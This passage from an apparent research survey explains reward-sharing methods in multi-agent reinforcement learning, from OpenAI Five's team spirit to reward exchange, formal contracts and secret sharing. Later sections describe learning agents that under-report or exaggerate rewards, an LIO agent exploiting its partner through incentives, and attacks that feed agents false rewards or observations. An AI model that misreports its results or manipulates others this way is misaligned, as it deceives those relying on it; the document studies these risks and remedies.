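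Berner and colleagues started low because it reduced the variance of the learning updates early on, giving heroes a clearer reward for learning to fight. Some arithmetic shows how large this effect can be. A hero's own raw reward has a weight of 1 − τ + τ/5 in the mixture, and each teammate's has a weight of τ/5. If the teammates' rewards fluctuate independently and by similar amounts, four of them together fluctuate twice as much as one:

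| Team spirit τ | Weight on own reward | Weight on each teammate's | Own weight divided by teammates' combined noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | No noise from teammates |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 6.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

At τ = 1, earning 1 raises a hero's reward by only 0.2, and its teammates' luck also moves that reward up and down. The learning algorithm can average out this noise, but it needs many more games. This is the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which actions led to a reward.

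Small-scale tests supported starting with a low τ. Berner and colleagues rated skill on a scale where random play scores 0, a simple scripted program about 105 and the version that beat the champions 254. Heroes reached ratings below 125 fastest with τ = 0, and ratings of 150 and 175 fastest with τ = 0.5. The developers expected τ = 1 to be best later in training, but these tests covered only early training.

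### Why full sharing can leave agents idle

An agent that receives an equal share of the team's reward has no incentive to shirk, because its objective is the team's total, but it can still learn to do nothing. Suppose one agent becomes competent before its teammate does. The teammate's clumsy attempts get in the way, so the shared reward falls when the teammate acts and recovers when it stays still. The teammate's algorithm therefore makes staying still more likely, and the teammate stops getting the practice it would need to become useful. The weak signal makes this worse, because one more worker changes the average very little when others already earn most of the reward.

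This is the lazy agent problem that McKee and colleagues saw in their populations of altruists. Because of it, even a designer who controls every agent has a reason to let each one keep some of its own reward.

### Learning how much to share

A designer could also let the agents adjust the shares themselves. In *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2021), each agent has two policies. The high-level policy sets the share of its reward that the agent gives each neighbour in a network, based on the agent's observation. The low-level policy selects ordinary actions and learns from the reward the agent keeps plus what its neighbours send.

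Yi and colleagues update the high-level policy infrequently and in small steps, because a sudden change in the shares would alter the reward that the low-level policy is trained to maximise. Each agent learns separately, but its training data must include the shares its neighbours chose at the same time step. Yi and colleagues compared this method with fixed shares, and for two of their three games they had to find the best fixed share by trial. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) credits the method with helping agents achieve collective behaviour.

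Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *D3C*, instead have agents adjust their shares to reduce the price of anarchy, a standard measure of how much a group loses when everyone acts selfishly. It uses losses, which agents try to minimise, in place of rewards:

$$\text{price of anarchy} = \frac{\text{total loss in the worst Nash equilibrium}}{\text{lowest possible total loss}}$$

In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Yang and colleagues used, each agent loses 2 if both defect and 1 if both cooperate. The total losses are therefore 4 and 2, and the price of anarchy is 4/2 = 2. Its minimum is 1, when the worst equilibrium is as good as the best outcome.

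Each D3C agent divides its loss into shares that add up to 1 and starts by keeping all of it. Agent 1 might end up learning from

$$\tilde f_1 = 0.9 f_1 + 0.3 f_2 + 0.5 f_3$$

if it keeps 0.9 of its own loss while agents 2 and 3 pass on 0.3 and 0.5 of theirs. The weights in this sum can add up to more than 1, since each agent decides only where its own loss goes. The group's total stays the same.

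Computing the price of anarchy exactly would mean finding both the best outcome and the worst equilibrium, which is impractical in large games. Gemp and colleagues consider only the strategies between the agents' current ones and those after their next update. This gives each agent an estimate it can calculate for itself:

$$\rho_i = 1 + \Delta t\left[\frac{d}{dt}\log \tilde f_i + \frac{\|\nabla_i \tilde f_i\|^2}{\bar\mu\,\tilde f_i}\right]_+$$

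The first term in the brackets is the rate at which the agent's mixed loss is rising. The second measures how strongly that loss still depends on the agent's own strategy, and μ̄ is a constant the designer chooses. The agent changes its shares unless the loss is falling fast enough to make the bracketed expression zero. In reinforcement learning, where these derivatives are hard to obtain, the agent tries slightly different shares for a while and moves them the opposite way if its loss goes up.

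D3C improved results for every agent and for the group in a Prisoner's Dilemma and in a traffic network with Braess's paradox, where adding a road makes everyone's journey longer because each driver takes the route that looks fastest. D3C does not guarantee the best outcome, and in longer games it fell short of the best cooperative strategies. Willis and colleagues suggest that this is because an extra penalty discourages agents from giving away more of their loss than they need to.

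### Reward exchange and the self-interest level

Willis and colleagues asked how little sharing would be enough. Under their reward exchange, every agent agrees in advance to keep a share s of its reward and split the rest equally among the others:

$$r_i' = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$$

In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets 0. After the exchange, one agent's reward is:

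| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 5(1 − s) |
| Agent defects | 5s | 1 |

Cooperating is better against a cooperator if s is below 0.6, and against a defector if s is below 0.8. Cooperation is therefore dominant, meaning it is the best choice whatever the partner does, once the agents exchange more than 0.4 of their rewards. The self-interest level of this game is 0.6, the most that each agent can keep, although at exactly 0.6 an agent facing a cooperator does equally well by defecting. In Willis and colleagues' version, a lone defector gets 4, so there is less to gain by defecting and the level is 3/4. The level is 2/3 in their versions of Chicken and the Stag Hunt.

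For two agents, the formula and the threshold of 0.4 are the same as for Peysakhovich and Lerer's prosocial agents, but here the agents actually transfer reward to each other. If two agents each keep 0.6 of their reward and one defects anyway, the cooperator receives 0.4 × 5 = 2 instead of nothing, and the defector keeps 3.

In the games that Willis and colleagues count as social dilemmas, the group's total reward rises whenever an agent switches to cooperation. The level always exists in these games and lies between 1/N and 1, because at s = 1/N each agent receives the group average and so benefits from raising the total.

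Escape Room falls outside this definition because a second agent at the lever may add nothing. In the one-shot version with two agents, exchange removes the original problem. If the other agent is at the door, pulling the lever earns a reward of 10 − 11s, which is better than nothing when s is below 10/11. But if the other agent is already pulling, going to the door is still better. Each agent now does best by doing the opposite of what the other does, and a rule that treats them identically can't decide who pulls.

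### Minimal transfers between unlike agents

Equal exchange can also move more reward than necessary. Willis and colleagues compared two games in which each of three agents gains 1 by defecting and gives the others a total of 3 by cooperating. In one game, the other two agents split the 3. In the other, the agents form a ring and the next agent gets all of it. With equal exchange, each agent can keep 3/5 of its reward in both games. In the ring, however, each agent depends on only one other, so it can keep 3/4 and give that agent the remaining quarter. An agent that cooperates then gives up 3/4 × 1 and gets back 1/4 × 3 from the next agent, so it breaks even.

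The difference grows with the size of the group. In a ring of ten agents with the same payoffs, equal exchange would leave each agent with 1/4 of its reward, because most of what it gives away goes to agents that can't affect it. If each agent shares only with the neighbour that can affect it, it keeps 3/4.

To find such arrangements, Willis and colleagues write the shares as a table with one row per agent and look for the table that maximises the smallest share any agent keeps of its own reward. Each row must add up to 1, and after the transfers no agent may gain by defecting, whatever the others do. This is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, but with N agents it has N × 2^(N−1) conditions to rule out gains from defection, or 5,120 for ten agents.

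Reward sharing raises a question of fairness when agents are unequal. Willis and colleagues tripled agent 1's rewards in their Prisoner's Dilemma, which made mutual cooperation worth 9 to agent 1 and 3 to agent 2. They also made a tiny deduction for defecting alone, so that cooperation still raises the total. Each agent can keep at most half of its own reward. Agent 2 must give its other half to agent 1, but agent 1 needs to give agent 2 only 1/18 to secure its cooperation. The remaining 8/18 of agent 1's reward isn't needed to secure agent 2's cooperation, but agent 1 would defect if it kept any of it.

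If agent 2 gets this surplus, both finish with 6, although agent 1 would have received 9 if both had cooperated without transfers. Willis and colleagues suggest giving the surplus to a neutral "lawyer" who pays it out only to agents that cooperated. When both cooperate, the surplus is 4, and splitting it equally leaves agent 1 with 8 and agent 2 with 4. The lawyer has to observe who cooperated, which the plain exchange of shares does not require.

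An agent might also refuse to sign an agreement that guarantees the best total reward, because it expects to do better alone. In Willis and colleagues' version of Chicken, an agent that expects its partner to yield can get 4 by daring, compared with 3 if both accept the transfers and cooperate.

### Estimating the level in longer games

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated the threshold for games with many steps by training agents, because these games have no payoff table from which to calculate it. They started from selfish policies, the hardest case, and increased the sharing until the group cooperated.

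Each agent learned separately, using PPO. Willis and colleagues began training with one agent and added the others one at a time, with all agents keeping their full rewards. They then lowered s in stages until every agent received the group average, with 9,000 episodes per stage and five runs in total. For each value of s, they measured the collective return at the end of training. They took as their estimate the largest s whose average return was not significantly worse than the best one.

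The table shows the results around the threshold for seven agents:

| Share each agent keeps | Commons Harvest: collective return | Cleanup: collective return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |

The estimated self-interest level is between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Cleanup. Agents could therefore keep about twice the 0.14 that each would get from an equal split among seven, and still cooperate.

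The threshold is clear in Commons Harvest, where the return nearly doubles between 0.33 and 0.29. It is less clear in Cleanup, where the return at 0.29 was lower than the best return with p = 0.06. That difference counts as significant only because Willis and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.1. With the usual cut-off of 0.05, both games would have the same estimate.

The estimates also depend on where training starts. When Willis and colleagues put together seven policies trained alone, the agents learned to cooperate even while keeping slightly more of their own rewards than the estimated level, though more slowly. The estimated level is therefore closer to the sharing needed to escape an established selfish outcome than to the least sharing that can ever work.

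In this second test, agents did best at the estimated level of sharing, better than with a full team reward. Willis and colleagues suggest that keeping more of their own reward made credit assignment easier and idle agents less likely. Groups were also inefficient under full sharing. In Commons Harvest, a single trained agent collected more apples than all seven together, so the group would have earned more if six agents had stayed away from the apples.

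In one recorded Cleanup group, an agent learned to clean all the time and never ate an apple, so without exchange it would have received no reward. If each agent keeps 0.25 of its reward and the six others each eat one apple, the cleaner gets 0.75 and each eater gets 0.875. The division of labour resembles the one LIO produced, but the agents share rewards by a fixed rule instead of a learned one.

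Exchange did not help in a third game, Externality Mushrooms, where mushrooms differ in who gets the reward for eating them. Mushrooms that reward everyone are a good choice even for a selfish agent, because eating them makes more of the same kind grow. Agents that hadn't trained in gradually larger groups didn't learn this and ate the mushrooms that rewarded only themselves. They did poorly because they hadn't learned what was in their own interest, though their results looked like those of a social dilemma.

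### Formal contracts

Reward exchange takes the same share of every reward, including rewards earned without harming anyone. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), agents instead agree on payments for particular behaviour. One agent proposes a contract before play starts, and any other agent can veto it. If all accept, the contract moves reward between them according to the state of the game and the actions they take. It can also include a payment on signing. Agents can still choose any action, but the payments are automatic.

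In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, a contract could fine a defector 2.5 and give the money to its partner. If both defect, the fines cancel:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Agent defects | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperation is now the dominant strategy. Both agents accept the contract because they expect to get 3 with it and 1 without it, and neither pays a fine if they cooperate. Wang and colleagues' single-round gifts can't achieve this because agents decide whether to give during play, whereas here they commit before they act.

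Christoffersen and colleagues prove that such contracts make every equilibrium maximise the group's total return, under four conditions:

1. Every agent observes the full state of the game.
2. The available contracts can set any payment for any combination of state and actions, up to the largest discounted return the game allows.
3. Only one agent can propose a contract, and the others can only accept or reject it.
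4. The equilibrium is subgame perfect, meaning each agent's policy is its best response from every state. This rules out empty threats, such as refusing to clean under a contract that makes cleaning worthwhile.

In the proof, the other agents reject any contract that leaves them worse off than playing without one. The proposer can therefore get at most the best possible total reward minus what the others would earn without a contract. It can reach that maximum with a contract that punishes any departure from the best joint policy, so it proposes such a contract.

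The proposer also takes the entire gain. In the one-shot Escape Room, both agents get 0 without a contract and could earn 9 together. Agent 1 can offer agent 2 a payment of 1 for pulling the lever, which exactly offsets agent 2's loss from pulling it, and keep the remaining 9. Coco-Q would give each agent 4.5. Limiting the size of payments could make contracts fairer but might lower the total. Letting several agents propose contracts doesn't solve the problem either, because the agents may then fail to reach the best total.

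Punishing the right agent under a contract requires identifying who deviated, which generally takes the current state and everyone's actions. The states before and after a move are enough if each agent's deviations lead to states that nobody else's behaviour could have produced. In Cleanup, for instance, the state of the river might show that someone stopped cleaning, but the contract would also need a way to determine who. Payments can take effect without any agent reading another's reward.

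### Testing contracts

The experiments used a much smaller set of contracts than the theorem assumes. For each game, Christoffersen and colleagues chose which behavior required a payment, and the agents chose only the amount. In Cleanup, the other agents paid an agent up to 0.2 for each piece of waste it removed. In their version of Commons Harvest, an agent paid up to 10 for eating an apple with fewer than four other apples nearby. In a traffic game, an ambulance lost 100 for each step of delay, while each car lost only 1. The ambulance could pay the cars ahead to let it through.

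Ordinary deep reinforcement learning struggled to choose contracts in Cleanup with four or eight agents. Early in training, agents respond badly even to good contracts, so the proposer can learn to avoid those contracts before the agents have learned how to act under them. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore split training into two stages. First they trained the agents under randomly chosen contracts. Then they froze the agents' behaviour in the game and trained them only to propose, accept and reject contracts.

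The experiments used groups of two, four and eight agents, with five runs each. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, contracts led to the best possible total reward for every group size. In the three games with many steps, the two-part method nearly always did at least as well as a central controller trained on the total reward, and often much better. This controller can fall short of the best possible result because the number of joint actions it must choose from grows exponentially with the number of agents.

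The exception was Commons Harvest with two agents, where selfish agents did best. They had so much space that they hardly affected each other, so there was little for a contract to fix. In a public goods game, where agents choose how much to invest in a shared fund, the two-part method did worse than both the central controller and ordinary training with contracts.

These results show that agents can learn to use a suitable type of contract, but not that they can discover which behaviour needs rewarding, because the designers had already decided that. Christoffersen and colleagues list learning this as future work.

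### What agents must see and enforce

The methods differ in what someone has to observe for reward to move correctly, and in what stops an agent from keeping reward it should pass on:

| Method | What someone must observe | What someone must enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Team spirit | Every hero's reward at each step | Nothing, since one developer trains all the heroes |
| Yi and colleagues' learned shares | Neighbours' shares and the rewards they send, matched by time step | Each agent passes on the share it chose |
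| D3C | The losses in each agent's mixture | Each agent learns from the mixed loss |
| Reward exchange and minimal transfers | How much each agent earned | Each agent pays the agreed share |
| Formal contracts | The states and actions that trigger payments | Each agent makes the agreed payments |

Under reward exchange, an agent can receive its share as one number, without a list of the others' rewards. But someone has to know what each agent earned, or an agent could underreport its reward and hand over less. Legal contracts could enforce the payments between companies, and Willis and colleagues also mention smart contracts, programs that automatically make a transfer when its conditions are met.

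If the share is fixed, the agents could also share their rewards just once, at the end of an episode. Their undiscounted totals would be the same, but the delayed rewards would be harder to learn from, like Hughes and colleagues' delayed penalties.

Formal contracts require measuring agents' behaviour instead of their rewards. This is easier if the relevant act is visible, such as removing waste from a river, and harder if the act is difficult to define or attribute to one agent. In one of Christoffersen and colleagues' games, Commons Harvest, agents did have access to each other's rewards, because they observed how many apples each agent had eaten on the previous step and every apple was worth 1.

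## From 2020: reasons for assuming access to rewards, and objections

Most of the methods so far need someone to read every agent's reward, often at every time step. The papers seldom explain why agents would have this access. Wei and colleagues built access into the learning problem, and Hughes and colleagues simply allowed it. Wang and colleagues assumed it to isolate the effects of evolution, which justifies the assumption only for that experiment. In 2020, Yang and colleagues argued more broadly that agents need this information to use incentives sensibly. The other reasons below are inferences from how researchers build and train their agents.

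### Reasons for the assumption

The most practical reason is that a simulator already has the rewards. The program that runs Cleanup calculates every agent's reward at each step, so a programmer can easily pass the whole list to all the agents. This justifies the assumption if agents no longer need others' rewards once they leave the simulator. It doesn't justify it for agents that keep learning after deployment, or for those like Hughes and colleagues' that also need the rewards in order to act, because outside the simulator there may be no program that has the whole list.

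Centralised training, which gives agents extra information while they learn, is also standard practice, so others' rewards can seem like a small addition. But many of these methods are for teams with a single shared reward, where no agent has a private reward to reveal. Agents can also share observations and actions during training without sharing rewards, as Mohamed and colleagues' comparison learners do. Agents with different owners may not train together at all. Yang and colleagues rule out centralised training on a global reward partly because self-interested parties may not adopt it, though the standard version of their own algorithm gives each agent a perfect model of how the others learn.

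If one company owns all the agents, as with OpenAI Five, the agents have no reason to keep secrets from one another or lie. The company could then train them all on the group's total reward, and would need social preferences or payments only if that worked badly. It sometimes does, because a shared reward can leave agents idle. Hughes and colleagues add in an appendix that agents trained on a joint reward adapt too closely to their particular partners. Common ownership is a sound reason to assume access to rewards, but it doesn't cover agents whose interests conflict because they work for different people.

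An agent can have a social preference without observing other agents' rewards, even though the formulas for these preferences contain them. A formula defines what an agent cares about but leaves open how it learns the rewards. For example, a person can feel guilty about a colleague's smaller bonus after only guessing its size. Mohamed and colleagues conclude from their 2026 experiments that social preferences don't require agents to observe one another's rewards directly. Actual rewards can also be misleading. Hughes and colleagues list as a limitation that their agents respond to outcomes rather than predictions, which is a known problem in highly random games. If apples grow at random, a lucky agent can look greedy even though it behaved just like the others.

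Yang and colleagues argue that wherever incentives are feasible, agents must already know each other's rewards, because they need this to choose sensible incentives. This goes too far, because a buyer can find the right price without knowing the seller's costs. Suppose that, in the one-shot Escape Room, agent 1 doesn't know the penalty agent 2 receives for pulling the lever. It can offer 0.5 for a pull, then 1, then 1.5, and stop when agent 2 accepts. If the penalty later rises from 1 to 5, agent 2 stops pulling and agent 1 raises its offer. Agent 1 needs to see only whether agent 2 pulled the lever. The search could be slow if agent 2 takes many episodes to respond to each new offer. LIO needs the recipient's rewards only because of how it calculates incentives, and Yang and colleagues say that an agent could estimate those rewards.

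### Privacy

Hughes and colleagues raise privacy as an argument against training agents on the group's total reward. In realistic environments, they write, "one may not have access to the collective reward function, for privacy reasons". But their own agents observe each reward separately and could add them up, so the objection applies at least as strongly to inequity aversion.

*Achieving Collective Welfare in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Suggestion Sharing* (Jin, Wei and Montana, 2025) gives two examples. In a smart electricity grid, each household weighs its comfort against its bill, and prices rise for everyone when many households use power at once. They would all gain by spreading out their use, but each would rather let the others cut back. In a traffic network, drivers who all choose the fastest route cause a jam. A household's rewards depend on how much it values comfort,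 and a driver's depend on how much they value time, which can hint at a destination, a schedule or a willingness to pay.

Such details are easy to infer from a reward. Suppose a household's reward is its comfort minus its bill. A neighbour who knows the bill was 2 and sees a reward of 3 can work out that the comfort was worth 5. A monthly total would reveal little more than an average, but real-time access to rewards could show when people get home.

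Jin and colleagues also mention that messages about rewards can arrive late or contain errors. This matters even when agents have no reason to keep their rewards private, since inequity aversion stopped working when Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty.

Both examples are illustrations, not studies of what real households or drivers refuse to share. Jin and colleagues' remedy, in which agents exchange suggested actions instead of rewards, is not fully private either, because each agent still sends its neighbours its action probabilities for every state in an episode. Jin and colleagues themselves say that a household's electricity policy reflects its daily routine and finances.

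### Calculating with hidden numbers

One reply to the privacy objection is that agents can use a number without seeing it. Gohari, Hale and Topcu (2023), in *Privacy-Engineered Value Decomposition Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrate this for a team with a single shared reward. They start from value decomposition networks (VDN), an algorithm in which each agent i has its own value network Q_i and the sum of these networks estimates the team's return. Training changes agent i's network in proportion to

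$$\Big(r + \sum_j m_j\Big)\,\nabla Q_i, \qquad m_j = \gamma \max_{a'} Q_j(\tau_j', a') - Q_j(\tau_j, a_j)$$

Here r is the team's reward, τ_j is the record of what agent j has observed and done so far, and τ_j′ is the same record one step later. Agent i can calculate the gradient ∇Q_i from its own data and needs only the sum of the other agents' numbers m_j.

The agents calculate this sum by secret sharing. Suppose three agents have the numbers 4, 7 and 2, and do all their arithmetic with the last two digits only. Each agent splits its number into three random-looking pieces, keeps one and sends one to each of the others:

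| | Piece for agent 1 | Piece for agent 2 | Piece for agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 splits 4 | 61 | 30 | 13 |
| Agent 2 splits 7 | 25 | 44 | 38 |
| Agent 3 splits 2 | 90 | 5 | 7 |
| Total of the pieces each agent holds | 76 | 79 | 58 |

The agents announce only the totals in the last row. These add up to 213, and its last two digits, 13, give the sum of the agents' numbers, 4 + 7 + 2. No agent has seen another's number.

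Gohari and colleagues also add differential privacy, which puts noise into the training updates so that the finished network reveals little about any single record. They tested this on a map from the video game StarCraft II where three agents fight three enemies. With secret sharing alone, the agents won about as often as with ordinary VDN, and adding differential privacy reduced their win rate to 80% of VDN's.

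In these experiments, all the agents knew the team's reward, and the method kept their observations and actions private. It could also hide individual rewards from agents that need only the group's total. Under reward exchange, for example, an agent can work out its share from the total and its own reward. But the total reveals individual rewards when there are only two agents, since each can subtract its own reward to find the other's. In larger groups, all the agents but one could pool their rewards to find the remaining agent's.

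A sum isn't enough for inequity aversion, which compares an agent's rewards with those of each other agent, or for LIO, which needs each recipient's rewards at every step. With more elaborate encryption, agents could calculate an inequity penalty without showing the rewards behind it, but the penalty itself can reveal them. With two agents, a penalty for being behind reveals exactly how far behind the agent is. Encryption also doesn't verify that the numbers agents enter are true.

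### False reports

Suppose two agents agree to exchange half of their rewards, and each earns 3. If both report honestly, each hands over 1.5 and ends up with 3. If agent 1 reports 0 instead, it hands over nothing and still receives 1.5 from agent 2, so agent 1 ends up with 4.5 and agent 2 with 1.5.

In general, an agent that earns r₁ and reports r̂₁ ends up with

$$r_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\hat r_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat r_2$$

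so every unit it hides gains it half a unit, whatever the other agent reports. If both agents learn this, no reward changes hands and the exchange no longer supports cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, honest exchange of half the rewards makes cooperating worth 3 and defecting 2.5 against a cooperator. When both agents report 0, those values return to 3 and 5, and both defect.

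An ordinary learner would probably find this lie easily if it could choose its reports, because the gain arrives in the same step, unlike the benefit of a gift. In the reward-exchange experiments of the previous section, agents could not choose their reports because the simulator supplied the true rewards.

The most useful lie depends on how the partner uses the reported rewards. An agent with an inequity-averse partner also gains by under-reporting its rewards, because the partner then gets a guilt penalty for being ahead, or has less reason to fine the agent. If the partner maximises the sum of both rewards, exaggeration works better. An agent that reports ten times its true rewards and losses gets the partner to put the agent's interests first.

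Some rewards are easy to check. If every apple is worth 1 and everyone can see who eats, others will soon notice a false report. Auditors can inspect a company's revenue. But nobody can check how comfortable a household was, so private rewards are also the easiest to lie about.

### What mechanism design offers

In mechanism design, a branch of economics, researchers look for rules under which self-interested participants do best by telling the truth. In the best-known tool, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, all participants report what each outcome is worth to them, and the mechanism selects the outcome with the highest total reported value. It sets payments so that participants can't improve their own price by lying.

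In one version of the one-shot Escape Room, only agent 1 can use the door, gaining 10, and only agent 2 can pull the lever, losing 1. The mechanism has agent 2 pull the lever if agent 1's reported gain exceeds agent 2's reported loss. Agent 1 then gives up reward equal to the loss agent 2 reported, here 1, and agent 2 receives reward equal to the gain agent 1 reported, here 10. Agent 2 can't increase what it receives by claiming that it loses 5, and if it claims to lose more than 10, it misses a net gain of 9. Agent 1 can't reduce what it gives up by understating its gain, and if it claims to gain less than 1, the door stays shut.

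Agent 1 pays 1 while agent 2 receives 10, so someone else must supply the remaining 9. This is a general problem. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own value for a good, and either value could be higher, no voluntary scheme can guarantee every worthwhile trade without outside money. The agents could also collude. If agent 1 claims that the door is worth 1,000 to it, agent 2 receives 1,000 and can pass some of it back.

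Applying such a mechanism to reinforcement learning is harder, because nobody knows at the start what each outcome will be worth. In *Learning Dynamic Mechanisms in Unknown Environments* (2022), agents report their rewards as they go and the mechanism calculates a policy from the reports. If the mechanism explores first and then commits to a policy, it is asymptotically truthful, meaning that agents gain a negligible advantage from lying in the long run. This addresses false reports but not privacy, since the mechanism still collects everyone's rewards.

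*A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013) takes another approach, for a group that has to divide one joint reward. Each agent evaluates its peers and predicts how others will evaluate them, and both answers affect its share. In a large enough population of agents that reason by probability theory, each agent does best by answering honestly if the others do. The payments also balance, so no outside money is needed. But the joint reward is known, so nobody has to reveal private earnings. The scheme also assumes that agents don't collude, for example by paying a peer for a good evaluation, and agents that can send one another rewards could make such payments.

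*Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (2026) studies lying during learning. Agents train a model together by exchanging gradients, the directions in which each wants to adjust it, and an agent can distort its gradients to shift the model in its favor. The paper calls a procedure ε-incentive compatible if no agent can expect to gain more than ε by lying while the others are honest. In the exchange of half-rewards above, ε would have to be at least 1.5. The paper also notes that existing incentive schemes for collaborative learning all use payments or penalties to keep agents truthful. These results concern gradients, so they don't show that the same approach would work for reported rewards.

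*PIMbot* (2023) examines false incentives among learning robots rather than false reports of rewards earned. In one attack, a robot sends another the same large positive reward at every step, whatever the recipient does. This reward far outweighs the recipient's own, and the recipient cannot check what it receives. A constant reward doesn't favour one action over another within a step, but it can still change behaviour. In Yang and colleagues' Escape Room, for example, an episode ends when an agent leaves by the door, so a recipient would have a reason to keep the episode going.

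### Rewards on different scales

Even honest reports may not be comparable. Multiplying all of an agent's rewards by ten doesn't change its best policy, because

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, 10\,r_t\Big] = 10\,\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r_t\Big]$$

and the same policy achieves the maximum on both sides. For an independent learner, the scale is therefore arbitrary, apart from its effect on how smoothly the algorithm learns. It starts to matter once the rewards enter another agent's objective.

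In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, multiply agent 2's rewards by ten and leave agent 1's alone. Mutual cooperation now gives 3 and 30, and if agent 2 defects alone it gets 50. The equilibria change as follows:

| Agents' objective | Equilibria on the same scale | Equilibria with agent 2's rewards multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | Mutual defection | Mutual defection |
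| Equal weight on both rewards, or exchange of half | Mutual cooperation | Agent 1 cooperates, agent 2 defects |
| Advantageous inequity aversion, β = 0.5 | Mutual cooperation and mutual defection | Mutual defection |

When both agents weight the two rewards equally, agent 2 values mutual cooperation at (3 + 30)/2 = 16.5 and defecting against a cooperator at (0 + 50)/2 = 25, so it defects. Agent 1 keeps cooperating because it also values that outcome at 25, compared with 5.5 for mutual defection. The agents face the same choices as before, but agent 1 now receives 0 while agent 2 receives 50.

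Under inequity aversion, agent 2 is far ahead even when both cooperate, and defecting doesn't increase its guilt penalty enough to offset the extra reward. So agent 2 defects, and agent 1 then defects too. If the agents were also penalized for being behind, agent 1 would be penalized for a gap of 27 that exists only because of the units.

LIO also depends on the scale of rewards, because the incentives its agents give each other have a fixed maximum. If pulling the lever reduced an agent's reward by 10 instead of 1, a partner that could give at most 2 could not make up for the loss.

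The problem disappears if all rewards are amounts of money and the agents' owners only care about money. Otherwise, a designer can put the rewards on a common scale. Demir and colleagues' rescaling of reward traces cancels out a factor of ten exactly. But rescaling also removes differences that should count. In Christoffersen and colleagues' traffic game, the ambulance's penalty for delay is 100 times a car's. If rescaling made the two penalties equal, there would be no reason to let the ambulance through. The designer has to decide which differences are real, because this can't be determined from the rewards alone.

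### Exploitation through incentives

Access to rewards can also help an agent take advantage of others. In Yang and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, two LIO agents cooperated, but an LIO agent paired with an ordinary policy-gradient learner learned to defect while rewarding its partner for cooperating. The mixed pair's combined reward was close to −3, compared with −2 for mutual cooperation and −4 for mutual defection.

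The total of −3 matches the rewards from the environment, 0 for the defector and −3 for the cooperator, so it doesn't show how much the LIO agent gave. The ordinary learner needs to receive more than 1 from the LIO agent to cooperate. If it receives 1.5, it ends up with −1.5 per round, which is better than the −2 from mutual defection but worse than the −1 it would get if both cooperated. The LIO agent gets 0, as Yang and colleagues deducted nothing for giving rewards in this game. The recipient did worse in the lopsided Escape Room from the section on payments, where it lost more by pulling the lever than it received.

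Yang and colleagues leave open how to prevent such misuse. *Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) reviews the risk for methods that let agents change one another's rewards. In one scenario, set in Commons Harvest, an agent that can give unlimited rewards uses them to get the others to stop exploring, then keeps most of the apples for itself. The recipients can't tell that the rewards are steering them away from a better policy.

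The scenario is hypothetical, and most of the evidence in the review is warnings and limitations from earlier papers. The most dramatic result shows how fragile a trained team can be, but the attack changed observations rather than rewards. In StarCraft II, manipulating what one agent observed cut its team's win rate from 98.9% to 0%.

Chelărescu also considers defences, such as punishing agents that get unfairly far ahead, as inequity-averse agents do. The punishing agent would first have to work out whether the others succeeded through deception, and it would also need to know their rewards.

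### Refusing a payment

One protection is to let agents refuse payments. Yang and colleagues assume in LIO that agents can't, but they suggest that a more intelligent agent might accept only some payments, depending on how the giver behaves. Chelărescu similarly points out that if agents can't refuse the rewards and punishments from Baumann and colleagues' planner, the outcome depends on the planner's good intentions. Letting several planners compete might improve their predictions, but the planners might also compete by deceiving the agents that choose between them.

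Chelărescu (2021), in *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis, tested refusal in LIO. The thesis measures exploitation as the amount by which an agent would have done better as an independent learner:

$$e_i = \max\left(0,\; G_i^{\text{independent}} - G_i^{\text{LIO}}\right)$$

The second return includes the incentives the agent received. The test game was a two-agent Escape Room where the door gives a reward of 1.1 instead of 10. Independent learners stayed where they were and got 0. With LIO, one agent learned to pull the lever and kept pulling it after the incentives stopped, which left it below 0 while the other agent collected the reward at the door.

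Chelărescu then gave the agents an action that discards incoming rewards, although the sender's own reward is still reduced. This ended the exploitation but also the cooperation, and both agents finished at 0.

The game is a hard test because the pair can gain only 1.1 − 1 = 0.1 in total, and both agents benefit only if the payment is between 1 and 1.1. With the usual reward of 10, a much wider range of payments would benefit both. But the measure would not detect an unpaid lever-puller, because independent learners in that version both rush to the closed door and lose 1 each, the same as the lever-puller loses.

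Refusing rewards may also be hard to learn for the same reason as giving them. The rewards LIO agents give are never negative, so refusing one can only reduce the recipient's immediate reward. Any benefit comes later, if the giver learns to offer more or the recipient avoids a habit that would reduce its future reward. Chelărescu proposes that recipients look ahead through a learning update when deciding whether to refuse, as LIO agents do when deciding how much to give.

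In Cleanup, one LIO agent finished with a return of about +100 and the other with −60, whereas independent learners got about +5 each. The agent on −60 collected the apples and gave away more reward than it earned. When it tried to give less, its partner stopped cleaning. The pair's total of 40 was four times what independent learners earned together, but refusing rewards would not have helped the agent that gave them. That agent probably gave away too much because it had almost no reason to learn to give less. Chelărescu kept Yang and colleagues' settings, which barely penalise giving in Cleanup, but subtracted the full amount given when calculating the returns.

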